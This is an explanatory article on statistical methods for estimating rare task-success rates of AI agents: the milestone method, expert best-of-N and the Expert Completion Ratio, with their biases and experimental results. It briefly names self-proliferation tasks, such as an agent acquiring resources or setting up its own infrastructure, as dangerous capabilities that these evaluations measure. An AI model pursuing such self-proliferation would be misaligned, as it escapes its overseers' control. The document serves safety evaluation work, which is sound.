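# Estimating task solve rates from expert judgements of steps: the assumptions and their biases

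## Solve rates and two earlier ways to estimate small ones

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that prompts it repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results, until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. Developers and safety researchers give agents long tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or setting up a server, to estimate how likely the agents are to finish them. If a task is dangerous, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success can matter, but a chance that small takes many runs to measure. Some methods therefore break a run into steps, have a human expert judge the agent's work at each step, and multiply the resulting probabilities to estimate the solve rate for the whole task. The main example is the Expert Completion Ratio, a method from 2024. It developed from two slightly older techniques, the milestone method and expert best-of-N,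 which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

### Solve rates and the end-to-end estimate

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria, a trial (or run) as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The guide distinguishes the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves behind, from what the agent writes. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The surrounding software counts as part of the agent, so changing the tools makes a new agent even if the model stays the same.

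Because the model's output varies from run to run, the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. The solve rate is the probability that one run completes the task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines it formally. Each run has a result r, which is 1 if the grader accepts the run and 0 if it does not. The solve rate, p, is the average of r over every run the agent could produce, weighted by each run's probability. For a given agent, task and grader, p is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly. A different agent or a stricter grader may have a different p on the same task.

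The direct way to measure p is to run the agent from the beginning N times without help, count the successes C, and report C/N, the end-to-end estimate. Milletarì and Kundu model each run as a Bernoulli trial, like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p, so we can work out how good the estimate is with textbook statistics.

Statisticians judge an estimator by its bias and its variance. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average result, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, and the true value. The end-to-end estimate, C/N, has no bias because its results average to p. Variance is the mean squared distance of the results from their own average, and for C/N it equals p(1 − p)/N. Its square root, the standard error, is in the same units as p and gives the typical size of the error in C/N. If a method has a small variance and a large bias, repeated experiments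 give similar results that are far from the true value.

### Why rare success defeats direct measurement

Long tasks tend to have low solve rates because errors accumulate. If an agent gets through each step with probability 0.9, and any error is final, it completes twenty steps about 12% of the time and fifty steps about 0.5% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.95 per step triples the rate for twenty steps, to 36%. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives this sensitivity as a reason to measure small solve rates accurately, because a slight improvement in the error rate can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Another reason is that an agent may attempt a task many times. With a solve rate of one in a thousand, an agent that makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

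For a task that the agent solves half the time, 100 runs give a standard error of five percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. If the solve rate p is 0.001, the same 100 runs give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times p itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p takes roughly 100/p runs, or 100,000 for this task.

Højmark and colleagues point out that an agent needs 1/p runs on average to produce its first success, which is a large number when p is small. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives an example from robotics, where the rare event is a failure. At a failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure and about 280,000 to produce a hundred. The average also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because after 1/p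 runs there is still a 37% chance of having seen no success.

An evaluator who stops well short of 1/p runs will usually report zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) reports more generally that if a model gives an event a low enough probability, an estimate from direct sampling will almost certainly be zero. A zero result still puts an upper limit on the rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact limit after n trials without an event as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. For 100 failures in 100 runs and α = 0.05, the limit is 2.95%. This result excludes higher solve rates at 95% confidence, but it hardly helps to tell a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

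Repeated failures can also come from a broken task. Anthropic warns that this is the usual cause when a frontier model fails every one of many runs. For example, a test may look for a file at a path the instructions never mentioned. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, which shows that the task is solvable. Even after that check, the true solve rate may still be close to zero for tasks chosen to be at the edge of an agent's ability, and estimating it then requires another method.

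Any substitute for direct measurement is likely to be biased, and the direction of the bias matters. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often small language models produce a given token (a word or part of one) when the true probability is between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. They note that an underestimate can miss a real failure mode, while an overestimate raises false alarms or misdirects auditing effort. In their experiments, the less biased of two leading methods generally did better when both kinds of error were about equally bad, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. Underestimates are much worse in tests for dangerous capabilities, so it is a problem that both of the 2024 methods mostly underestimate.

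### The milestone method

Suppose a task has natural stages, and no run can finish the task without passing all of them in order. Phuong and colleagues called these stages milestones and measured each stretch separately. For the first milestone the agent starts from the beginning. For each later one the evaluator prepares a start state, a situation in which the earlier milestones are already complete, and sets the agent going from there. The share of runs that pass a milestone from its start state estimates a conditional probability, namely the chance of passing this milestone given that the agent has passed the ones before it. Writing Mᵢ for the event that the agent has passed milestone i, the solve rate is the product

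p = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

Phuong and colleagues applied this to self-proliferation tasks, such as acquiring resources or setting up an agent's own infrastructure. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), Phuong's team ran the agent ten times at each milestone and used a Bayesian calculation to combine the results into an upper bound on the solve rate. Højmark and colleagues use the simpler product of observed shares, which matches the mean of that calculation when the prior contributes nothing.

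Start states can come from a human-written solution or from the agent's own work. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution, completed up to the milestone in question. Højmark and colleagues used the agent's own work. They ran the agent as far as the first milestone 100 times and saved each transcript, along with the number of messages the agent had left from an allowance of 30. For the second milestone they ran the agent another 100 times, each time continuing from a successful transcript picked at random. They did the same for later milestones.

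This choice affects whether the product equals the solve rate. The product formula is exact for any agent if every successful run passes the milestones in order and the later runs start from situations in the same proportions as the agent would reach them itself. Starting from a human solution breaks the second condition. The human's work may be easier to continue than the messier work an agent usually leaves, or harder if it takes an approach the agent would not have chosen.

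The method reduces the variance of the estimate. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one time in twenty, so that the solve rate is 1/400, or 0.25%. If the evaluator makes 100 complete runs, about five reach the second half of the task, and the other 95 yield no information about it. In 78% of such experiments, no run succeeds and the estimate is zero. Alternatively, the evaluator can stop each run once it has passed or failed the first milestone, then make 100 separate runs at the second from a state in which the first is complete. If the two halves are about equally long, this takes about the same total run time. The estimate is then zero only if at least one of the two batches contains no successes, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

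The end-to-end estimate has a variance of 0.0025 × 0.9975/100, or 2.49 × 10⁻⁵. The milestone estimate has a variance of 2.60 × 10⁻⁶, which is lower by a factor of about 9.6. The standard errors are 0.50 and 0.16 percentage points respectively, for a solve rate of 0.25%. Neither estimate is precise, but the milestone estimate at least gives the order of magnitude. Dividing the same task into four equal milestones, with 100 runs at each, would lower the variance by a factor of about 27 relative to the end-to-end estimate.

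The milestone figure comes from the exact variance of a product of independent estimates, which Vitoratou, Ntzoufras and Moustaki (2013), in *Explaining the behavior of joint and marginal Monte Carlo estimators*, take from Goodman (1962). With conditional rates pᵢ and N runs at each milestone, it is

Var = ∏ (pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N) − ∏ pᵢ².

Each bracket is the average square of one estimated rate, which equals its squared mean plus its variance. Because the estimates are independent, multiplying the brackets gives the average square of their product. Subtracting the square of the product's mean then gives the product's variance.

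In their proof that milestones reduce variance, Højmark and colleagues use a shorter formula for the variance, p² times the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/(N pᵢ). It leaves out the cross terms, in which two or more factors vary together. This makes little difference in the example above, where the shorter formula gives a gain of 10.5 instead of 9.6. But with ten runs per milestone, the number Phuong and colleagues used, it gives only about half the true variance (2.4 × 10⁻⁵ against 4.6 × 10⁻⁵). The cross terms matter whenever the evaluator can expect only a handful of successes at a milestone, which is usual on hard tasks.

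Their conclusion survives the correction. For two milestones, the end-to-end variance exceeds the exact milestone variance by

p₁p₂(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × (1/N)(1 − 1/N),

which is never negative, and adding milestones one at a time extends the result to any number of them. The expression also shows where the gain disappears. If the agent nearly always passes one of the two milestones, splitting the task there achieves almost nothing.

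An end-to-end experiment averages a product, since each run counts as 1 only if it succeeds at every milestone, whereas the milestone method multiplies averages. Vitoratou and colleagues compared these two calculations on a problem in Bayesian statistics, using 50,000 simulated points. For one of their estimators, multiplying averages cut the error from 2.21 to 0.07 on a logarithmic scale. They stress that averaging the product is always valid, while multiplying averages relies on independence. The milestone method relies less on independence when its start states come from the agent's own successful runs, because the saved transcript preserves whatever an early stage did that affects the agent's later chances.

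The idea of reaching a rare event through a chain of more likely ones predates 2024. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues place the method in the tradition of multilevel splitting, which they trace to Kahn and Harris (1951), and Højmark and colleagues compare it to subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering. Parulekar and Liu have since adapted splitting to the internal activations of language models. They start with a population of samples, discard those that score below a threshold, copy and perturb the survivors, and repeat with a higher threshold. They estimate the event's probability by multiplying the fractions that survive each round.

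That procedure takes its thresholds from the samples themselves, whereas milestones come from a person's idea of how the task should go, which an agent may not follow. If a run reaches the right answer by skipping or reordering milestones, the milestone method still counts it as a failure, so the product of the milestone success rates underestimates the solve rate. Højmark and colleagues found this underestimation on most of their ten test tasks when they graded only the final answer.

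### Expert best-of-N

If the agent fails every run at even one milestone, the product is zero. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues tried to measure how much human help the agent needed. Before each of the agent's messages, the evaluator samples N candidate continuations from the model and sorts them by the probability the model assigns to the full text of each. An expert reads down the list and picks the first continuation that seems likely to make progress. The agent continues from there, and the procedure repeats until the agent solves the task, submits a wrong answer or runs out of messages.

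To turn the picks into a probability, Phuong and colleagues used an idea from information theory. In an efficient code, naming a choice with prior probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so less likely choices take more bits. They gave the continuation at rank i a prior probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), so picking it takes log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The evaluator adds up the bits over the run, and a total of b bits converts to a solve rate of 2⁻ᵇ. Multiplying the picks' prior probabilities gives the same answer.

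| Rank of the expert's pick | Cost in bits | Factor in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 4.91 | 1/30 |
| 16 | 8.09 | 1/272 |

The prior is fairly reasonable. It falls as the rank rises, so an expert adds more bits by passing over more of the model's likelier continuations. It sums to 1 over an endless list, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. It falls more slowly than the obvious alternative, 1/2ⁱ, which would give rank 16 a probability of 1 in 65,536.

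The method works even on tasks that nobody can divide into milestones, and the expert's steering can bring out behaviour that the agent would almost never show alone. But it is laborious, because somebody has to read several continuations at every step of every run. Højmark and colleagues sampled 16 continuations per step and made only three guided runs per task. They left out of the average any run that failed even with the expert's help, because a probability of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits.

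The problem is that the estimate halves even when the model's top-ranked continuation is fine and the expert accepts it (first row of the table). One of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, a deliberately trivial baseline, asks the agent to submit the number 1, then repeatedly double it and submit the result, through eight milestones. An agent built on GPT-3.5 solved it in 96 of 100 unaided runs. Eight first-rank picks add up to eight bits and give 1/256, or about 0.004, which is the estimate they report for expert best-of-N. That estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 250.

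The penalty also depends on how many messages the agent takes, not on how difficult the task is. An agent that did the same arithmetic in sixteen short messages would get an estimated solve rate of 1 in 65,536. Another prior would not remove the problem, because a first-rank pick lowers the estimate unless rank 1 has a prior probability of 1, which would leave no probability for the other ranks.

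Højmark and colleagues argue that no function converts bit counts to solve rates, so fitting a curve to tasks where both are known would not fix the conversion. An easy task with a high solve rate and a low bit count can be lengthened with trivial steps, such as printing "hello world" after the agent has found a bug. Each extra step adds one bit and leaves the solve rate almost unchanged, so after enough of them the easy task has the same bit count as a hard task with a low solve rate. A function of the bit count would then give both tasks the same solve rate, although their actual rates are very different.

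Whole bits may only bring the two counts to within half a bit of each other, since the hard task's total need not be a whole number. That is close enough to rule out any usable curve, but a second example makes the match exact. Suppose the expert takes the first-ranked continuation at every step of two eight-step tasks, for eight bits each. All sixteen continuations at every step of the first task are useful, while only the top one is in the second, where the agent writes a useful continuation about one time in sixteen. The tasks get the same count because it depends on the rank of the first useful continuation, not on how many useful ones are ranked below it. If a bad step is fatal, the agent nearly always solves the first task and solves the second about once in four billion runs.

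The method should have used the factor given by importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. Importance sampling draws samples from an altered process that produces the event often, then weights each result to undo the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability of x under the original process, q(x) its probability under the altered one, and f(x) equal 1 if x is a success and 0 otherwise. As Dorman and colleagues set it out for language models, the average of f under p equals the average of w × f under q, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x), because multiplying by w cancels q and leaves p. Over a run of several steps, the weight is the product of the weights at each step. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* computes it the same way for robots.

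In expert best-of-N, the altered process is the agent with an expert choosing its messages. Suppose that a share s of the agent's own continuations make progress, and that the expert picks among these in proportion to how often the agent writes them. Each useful continuation is then 1/s times as likely as without the expert, so q(x) = p(x)/s and the correct weight is s. If nearly every continuation helps, the weight should be close to 1, as Højmark and colleagues observe, but the best-of-N factor never exceeds 1/2. If only one continuation in sixteen helps and it happens to be first on the list, the correct weight is 1/16 but the best-of-N factor is 1/2, which is eight times too large. The method can therefore overestimate or underestimate the solve rate, although its estimates were below the measured rate on all ten of Højmark and colleagues' tasks.

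The weight s is exact only under those assumptions. An expert who takes the highest-ranked useful continuation, or the one that looks best, does not choose among useful continuations in proportion to their probability. Importance sampling also requires that the altered process can reach every successful run that the original could. If an expert always rejects a kind of continuation that looks mistaken, but from which the agent would sometimes have recovered, those successes never appear in the sample, and no weight can restore them. An expert can still estimate s without any ranking, by counting how many of the sampled continuations make progress, and the Expert Completion Ratio uses that count.

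## How the hybrid estimate is made and how it scored

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, fidgetsinner and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Expert Completion Ratio. The post appeared in July 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, two months before the same team released the paper discussed in the previous section. The method is meant to work on tasks without natural milestones, as expert best-of-N does, while multiplying measured success rates, as the milestone method does. It treats every message the agent writes as a small milestone with its own success rate.

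### From counts to a solve rate

One guided run goes as follows:

1. When the agent is due to write a message, the evaluator samples N continuations from the model (ten in the post) and keeps any duplicates.
2. An expert reads all N and counts how many make progress on the task. If k of them do, the step rate is k/N.
3. The expert picks the best continuation, and the agent carries on from there.
4. The evaluator repeats these steps until the run ends, then multiplies the step rates.

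Suppose a run takes four steps, and the expert counts 10, 8, 5 and 9 useful continuations out of ten. The estimated solve rate is 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.36. Expert best-of-N would give the same run at most 1/16, or about 0.06, because each step halves its estimate even when the pick is ranked first.

Duplicates need to be kept because the share is meant to show how often the agent would do something useful if left alone. If the model writes the same correct command seven times and three different wrong ones, the step rate is 0.7. Removing duplicates would leave one correct command among four continuations, and the step rate would fall to 0.25. Expert best-of-N removes duplicates because it uses only the order of the list. For the hybrid estimate, Højmark and colleagues still sorted the continuations by their probability under the model, but only to make grading easier.

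The share k/N estimates s, the importance-sampling weight from the previous section. Easy steps therefore barely lower the estimated solve rate, however many the task contains. This removes the main fault of expert best-of-N, although the weight is not exact when the expert always picks the best continuation.

If the method's assumptions hold, it can save a lot of computation. For example, if a task takes six messages, the agent gets each one right 30% of the time, and any mistake is fatal, the solve rate is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Three guided runs produce at most 180 continuations for the expert to read. By the exact variance formula for products, the average of the three raw estimates has a standard error of about 0.9 times the solve rate. That is imprecise, but an evaluator would need about 1,600 complete unaided runs to match it.

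The method reduces sampling less when the difficulty is concentrated in one step. If the agent writes a useful continuation at some step only once in a hundred attempts, a sample of ten will contain none about 90% of the time, leaving the expert nothing good to pick. The method is therefore better suited to tasks with many moderately hard steps than to tasks with one nearly impossible step, unless the evaluator samples far more continuations at that step. It also takes more of the expert's time than best-of-N, in which the expert can stop reading at the first useful continuation. With ten continuations per message, the expert has to read 300 continuations for a 30-message run.

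### The prior at each step

Ten useful continuations out of ten do not prove that the agent never fails at a step, and none out of ten do not prove that it always fails. To allow for this, Højmark and colleagues borrowed the Bayesian calculation from the milestone method. It treats each true step rate as an unknown number and describes the uncertainty about it with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Before the expert has counted anything, the parameters express a prior belief. They act like α successes and β failures that the evaluator has already seen. After k useful continuations out of N, the updated belief (the posterior) is a Beta distribution with parameters α + k and β + N − k, and its mean is

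(α + k) / (α + β + N).

*Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, gives an example of a beta prior with α = 7 and β = 3, which has a mean of 0.7. After two successes in ten trials, the posterior mean is 9/20, or 0.45, halfway between the prior mean and the observed rate of 0.2, because this prior counts for as much as ten trials. The review also covers systems that work only if every subsystem works, which is how the hybrid treats a run. If the posteriors for the steps are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so the estimate for the whole task can be found by multiplying the posterior means for the steps.

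A common choice is the uniform prior, α = β = 1, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Højmark and colleagues used a much weaker prior in the hybrid, α = β = 1/50. They wanted to limit the prior's influence but still allow a slight chance of failure at steps where all ten continuations made progress.

| Useful continuations out of 10 | Raw share | Step rate, uniform prior | Step rate, prior of 1/50 |
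|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.002 |

For the four-step run above, the uniform prior lowers the estimate from 0.36 to 0.29, while the weaker prior of 1/50 leaves it at 0.36. The gap widens as runs get longer. If the expert credits all ten continuations at each of 20 steps, the uniform prior gives (11/12)²⁰, or about 0.18, and the weaker prior gives (501/502)²⁰, or about 0.96. The expert found no bad continuations among 200, so 0.18 is hard to defend. The uniform prior brings back a milder version of the length penalty in expert best-of-N. It halves the estimate after eight perfect steps, whereas the weaker prior takes about 350.

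The published results show the weaker prior at work. In the trivial doubling task, eight perfect steps give (501/502)⁸, or 0.984, which is exactly the hybrid estimate that Højmark and colleagues report. A uniform prior would have given 0.50 for a task that the agent solves 96% of the time. (Some copies of the post have lost their fraction bars and show the parameters as 150. A prior that strong would have given 0.005.)

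At the other extreme, the prior can determine nearly the whole estimate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe "Implement paper", a self-proliferation task from the original Google DeepMind study in which two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The mean estimate is about one in 21,000 with DeepMind's uniform prior, but would be about one in 64 billion with the prior of 1/50. Ten failures per milestone are too few to support either figure, and the three-million-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of prior.

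Philipson (2008), in *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation*, discusses a related problem in engineering systems that fail if any part fails, such as space launch vehicles. The inferred failure probability can depend on whether the engineer combines priors and test results part by part or for the system as a whole. For agents, a prior that looks neutral for one step is far from neutral for a long task. Uniform priors on 20 steps imply an average solve rate of about one in a million before anyone has seen the agent work. The prior of 1/50 implies the same average, but it has a fiftieth of the weight, so a few observations can override it.

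A weak prior leads to overconfidence. After ten successes in ten attempts, the posterior with α = β = 1/50 gives only about a 1% chance that the true step rate is below 0.95. Yet a step with a true rate of 0.95 succeeds ten times out of ten in 60% of samples. The weak prior is a sensible choice for the central estimate, but an evaluator should not rely much on the narrow range around it.

### The ten-task experiment

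Højmark and colleagues compared the methods on ten tasks that require an agent to use a terminal, run Python code and solve logic or maths problems. Four of them (marathon pace, Secret Santa, food sales and freon volume) are adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. In the scavenger hunt, the agent solves a puzzle in each of a series of folders to find the next file. In the agent script task, it edits a simple program, runs it, and edits it again depending on the output. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for four tasks and GPT-4o for the other six.

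Højmark and colleagues ran each agent 100 times per task without help to get solve rates for comparison with the estimates. Besides the 30-message allowance, they limited each message to 1,024 tokens and set the temperature to 1, which samples from the model's probabilities without sharpening them. The agent had to submit intermediate answers as well as a final one, and software checked them against the known values, so each task could be scored in two ways. Ordered grading counts a run as solved only if the agent submits the correct value for every milestone in the right order, then the correct final answer. Outcome grading depends only on the final answer.

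Each hybrid estimate, like each best-of-N estimate, is the average of three guided runs on a task. According to the post, the expert saw ten continuations per step in both methods, although the later paper gives 16 for the same best-of-N figures. The team left failed runs out of the best-of-N average but counted an unfinished hybrid run as zero. Importance sampling supports the hybrid rule, because a failed run should add nothing to the sum but still count as a run. Leaving failures out can only raise the best-of-N estimates, which were still far too low.

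| Task | Model | Outcome grading | Ordered grading | Milestone estimate (97.5% limit) | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | GPT-3.5 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 (0.003) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Debugging program | GPT-3.5 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.364 (0.452) | 0.050 | 0.298 |
| Marathon pace | GPT-3.5 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.176 (0.232) | 0.000 | 0.082 |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.666 (0.753) | 0.138 | 0.648 |
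| Secret Santa | GPT-4o | 0.480 | 0.380 | 0.317 (0.398) | 0.017 | 0.364 |
| Scavenger hunt | GPT-4o | 0.790 | 0.460 | 0.392 (0.477) | 0.004 | 0.367 |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 0.950 | 0.730 | 0.769 (0.844) | 0.055 | 0.696 |
| Fibonacci square | GPT-4o | 0.290 | 0.270 | 0.248 (0.328) | 0.017 | 0.366 |
| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 0.910 | 0.580 | 0.556 (0.649) | 0.002 | 0.239 |
| Doubling | GPT-3.5 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.952 (0.966) | 0.004 | 0.984 |

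The milestone method does well under ordered grading, which enforces the method's assumption about order. Only the agent script task has a measured rate outside the milestone interval. Just seven of 100 runs passed that task's first milestone, all with poor work, and the agent then had to continue from that work. When the team started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate went from far too low to far too high, at 4.3% against a measured rate of 1%.

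Under outcome grading, the measured rates for seven of the ten tasks are above the upper limits of their milestone intervals. The rates for the Collatz sequence and marathon pace exceed the limit by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance with 100 runs. The other five exceed it by more, with the scavenger hunt and freon volume over by more than 25 points.

Evaluators concerned with what an agent can achieve usually care about the final result, so outcome grading is the fairer standard for comparing the methods. The scores below are mean absolute errors, calculated from the table above. The mean absolute error is the average distance between an estimate and the measured rate.

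| Method | Mean error, outcome grading | Mean error, ordered grading | Tasks underestimated, outcome grading | Correlation with outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone method | 0.14 | 0.04 | 10 of 10 | 0.91 |
| Expert Completion Ratio | 0.20 | 0.08 | 8 of 10 | 0.75 |
| Expert best-of-N | 0.55 | 0.43 | 10 of 10 | 0.21 |

The hybrid is much more accurate than expert best-of-N, as Højmark and colleagues had hoped. They concluded that it correlates better with the measured solve rates, and the figures support this. But the milestone method is closer to the outcome rate on eight of the ten tasks. The comparison somewhat favours milestones, because the team chose highly sequential tasks. The hybrid's main attraction is that it also works on tasks without clear stages, but the experiment included none.

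More than half of the hybrid's total error comes from freon volume and the scavenger hunt. For freon volume, the estimate is 0.239 and the measured rate is 0.91. The zero rule might explain part of this gap, since one unfinished run out of three lowers the average by a third. The team published only the averages, so it is unclear whether this happened. If one run scored zero, the other two averaged 0.36, and if two did, the remaining run scored 0.72, which is still well below 0.91. Without these two tasks, the hybrid's mean error falls to 0.11 and the milestone method's to 0.08, so the ranking does not depend on them.

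The hybrid overestimates only the Fibonacci and doubling tasks. Both differences are less than two standard errors of the measured rate, so they could be chance. Several of the underestimates are too large for noise in the measured rates to explain. But the experiment had only three guided runs per task, which gives little evidence of how much the hybrid estimate itself varies between sets of runs.

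A more serious limitation is that nine of the ten tasks have solve rates of 25% or more, which an evaluator can measure directly by running the agent 100 times. Agent script is the only task with a low rate. There the hybrid and expert best-of-N both give 0.008, about a quarter of the measured 0.03, and the milestone estimate is lower by a factor of 30. These differences barely affect the mean errors, which are based on absolute distances, because all three estimates are within 0.03 of the measured rate. The measured rate is also uncertain, since three successes in 100 runs are compatible with anything from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence about rates of one in a thousand or less, the range where evaluators need an indirect method. Højmark and colleagues explained that measuring the true rates of harder tasks would have cost too much, and they planned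 to test more of them.

### What became of the method

The later paper, which Højmark and colleagues presented at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, omits the Expert Completion Ratio without explanation. Its results table matches the post's, minus the hybrid column. Højmark and colleagues offer no replacement for the expert methods they criticise, and instead recommend adapting techniques from the study of rare events. One is weighted ensemble sampling, which runs many copies of a process at once, duplicates the promising ones and adjusts their weights to keep the probabilities right. In the post, they had already advised against using any method except end-to-end measurement for critical decisions.

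Nobody appears to have published a test of the hybrid since. Part of the team moved on to predicting agents' benchmark scores from quantities such as training compute and release date, with no expert judging individual steps (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*). Parulekar and Liu have followed the recommendation to use rare-event sampling, but they estimate the probability of single tokens, which is much simpler than estimating the probability of solving a long task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues (October 2026) cite the 2024 paper for its analysis of the milestone and best-of-N methods but do not discuss the hybrid.

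The only published scores for the hybrid thus come from models now far behind the frontier. Newer agents can do much longer tasks, but evaluators still encounter tasks that an agent almost never completes. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 69 programming tasks in which agents build on their own earlier code, the strongest model passed 56.8% of steps but solved only 18.5% of tasks. On 38 of the tasks, every model failed all four of its attempts. Four failures give very little information about a solve rate, so these tasks would be a natural place to try the hybrid.

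### What the product assumes

Multiplying the step rates gives the true solve rate only under certain conditions. Højmark and colleagues called the conditions about rejected continuations and branches especially crucial.

- Success at one step does not change the chance of success at another. No shared cause, such as a misread instruction, affects several steps of the same run.
- A continuation that the expert judges a failure never leads to a solved task, so the agent makes no recoveries.
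- Every continuation that the expert credits with progress leads to the same later step rates as the branch the run actually follows.
- The expert counts correctly, and another expert would arrive at the same counts.

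## Whether success at one step depends on success at another

An evaluator who multiplies the steps' overall success rates assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently of each other. If they don't, the result can be far too low or too high. Multiplying conditional rates, meaning each step's success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded, gives the exact solve rate however strongly the steps depend on each other.

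### Conditional and overall step rates

A step's overall rate is the share of all runs that pass it, including runs that failed an earlier step. Its conditional rate is the share that pass it among runs that passed every earlier step. Suppose 100 runs attempt a two-step task. Fifty pass the first step, and 41 of those also pass the second. Of the 50 that fail the first step, 9 pass the second. The second step has an overall rate of (41 + 9)/100, or 0.5, and a conditional rate of 41/50, or 0.82.

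Write aᵢ for the overall rate of step i and cᵢ for its conditional rate. If a run solves the task exactly when it passes every step, the solve rate is the same product as in the milestone method:

p = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

In the example this gives 0.5 × 0.82, or 0.41, the share of runs that passed both steps. The formula holds under any kind of dependence, because each factor counts only the runs that have passed every step so far. The independence product, a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ, is 0.25 in the example. It is guaranteed to equal the solve rate only if the steps are independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out both products for AI agents and derive the gap between them.

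A shared cause can make the task's solve rate very different from the product of the step rates. Suppose the agent misreads an instruction at the start of half its runs. Those runs pass each of five steps with probability 0.1, while the other runs pass each step with probability 0.9. Within each group, the steps are independent.

| Step | Overall rate | Conditional rate | Independence product so far | Share of runs with no failure so far |
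|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.820 | 0.250 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.890 | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.899 | 0.063 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.031 | 0.295 |

Multiplying the step rates as if they were independent gives 0.03, but the true solve rate is 0.30. The pass rate rises after a passed step because passing is evidence that the agent read the instruction correctly. Of the runs that pass step 1, nine in ten read it correctly, so their pass rate at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives an example from sales tax, where an agent that puts a transaction in the wrong class may then also get the jurisdiction, the rate and the exemptions wrong.

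In the milestone method, start states saved from the agent's own successful runs preserve its correct reading of the instruction, but human-written ones do not. With human-written states, if each new run independently has a 50% chance of misreading the instruction, every milestone has a success rate of 0.5 and the product falls back to 0.03.

In the Expert Completion Ratio, the expert has judged at each step that the run passed every earlier one. The counts therefore estimate conditional rates, but only for the one history that the run followed. Suppose the misreading shows in the agent's first message and the expert notices it. The expert then credits 45% of continuations at step 1 and 90% at each later step, so the estimate is 0.45 × 0.9⁴, or 0.30, which is the correct value. If the expert misses the misreading, the estimate depends on which branch the run follows.

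The shared cause may also lie outside the agent's messages. Suppose a server is faulty in half of all runs, with the same effect on the step rates. A guided run then gives an estimate of about 0.59 if the server works and almost zero if it is faulty. The average over many guided runs is 0.30, which is correct. Højmark and colleagues averaged whole-run products in this way. An evaluator who averaged the counts at each step across runs before multiplying would again get 0.03. But three guided runs are too few to average over such a cause. The server is faulty in all three runs in one experiment out of eight, which gives an estimate close to zero, and works in all three equally often, which gives an estimate of twice the true rate.

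### The size and direction of the error

For two steps, the probability of passing both is

P(both) = a₁a₂ + ρ√(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. It is zero if the steps are independent, positive if they tend to succeed or fail together, and negative if success at one tends to go with failure at the other. Lin and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each has an overall rate of 1/2 and the agent passes both half the time. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the overall rates are the same but the agent never passes both. The independence product is 1/4 in either case.

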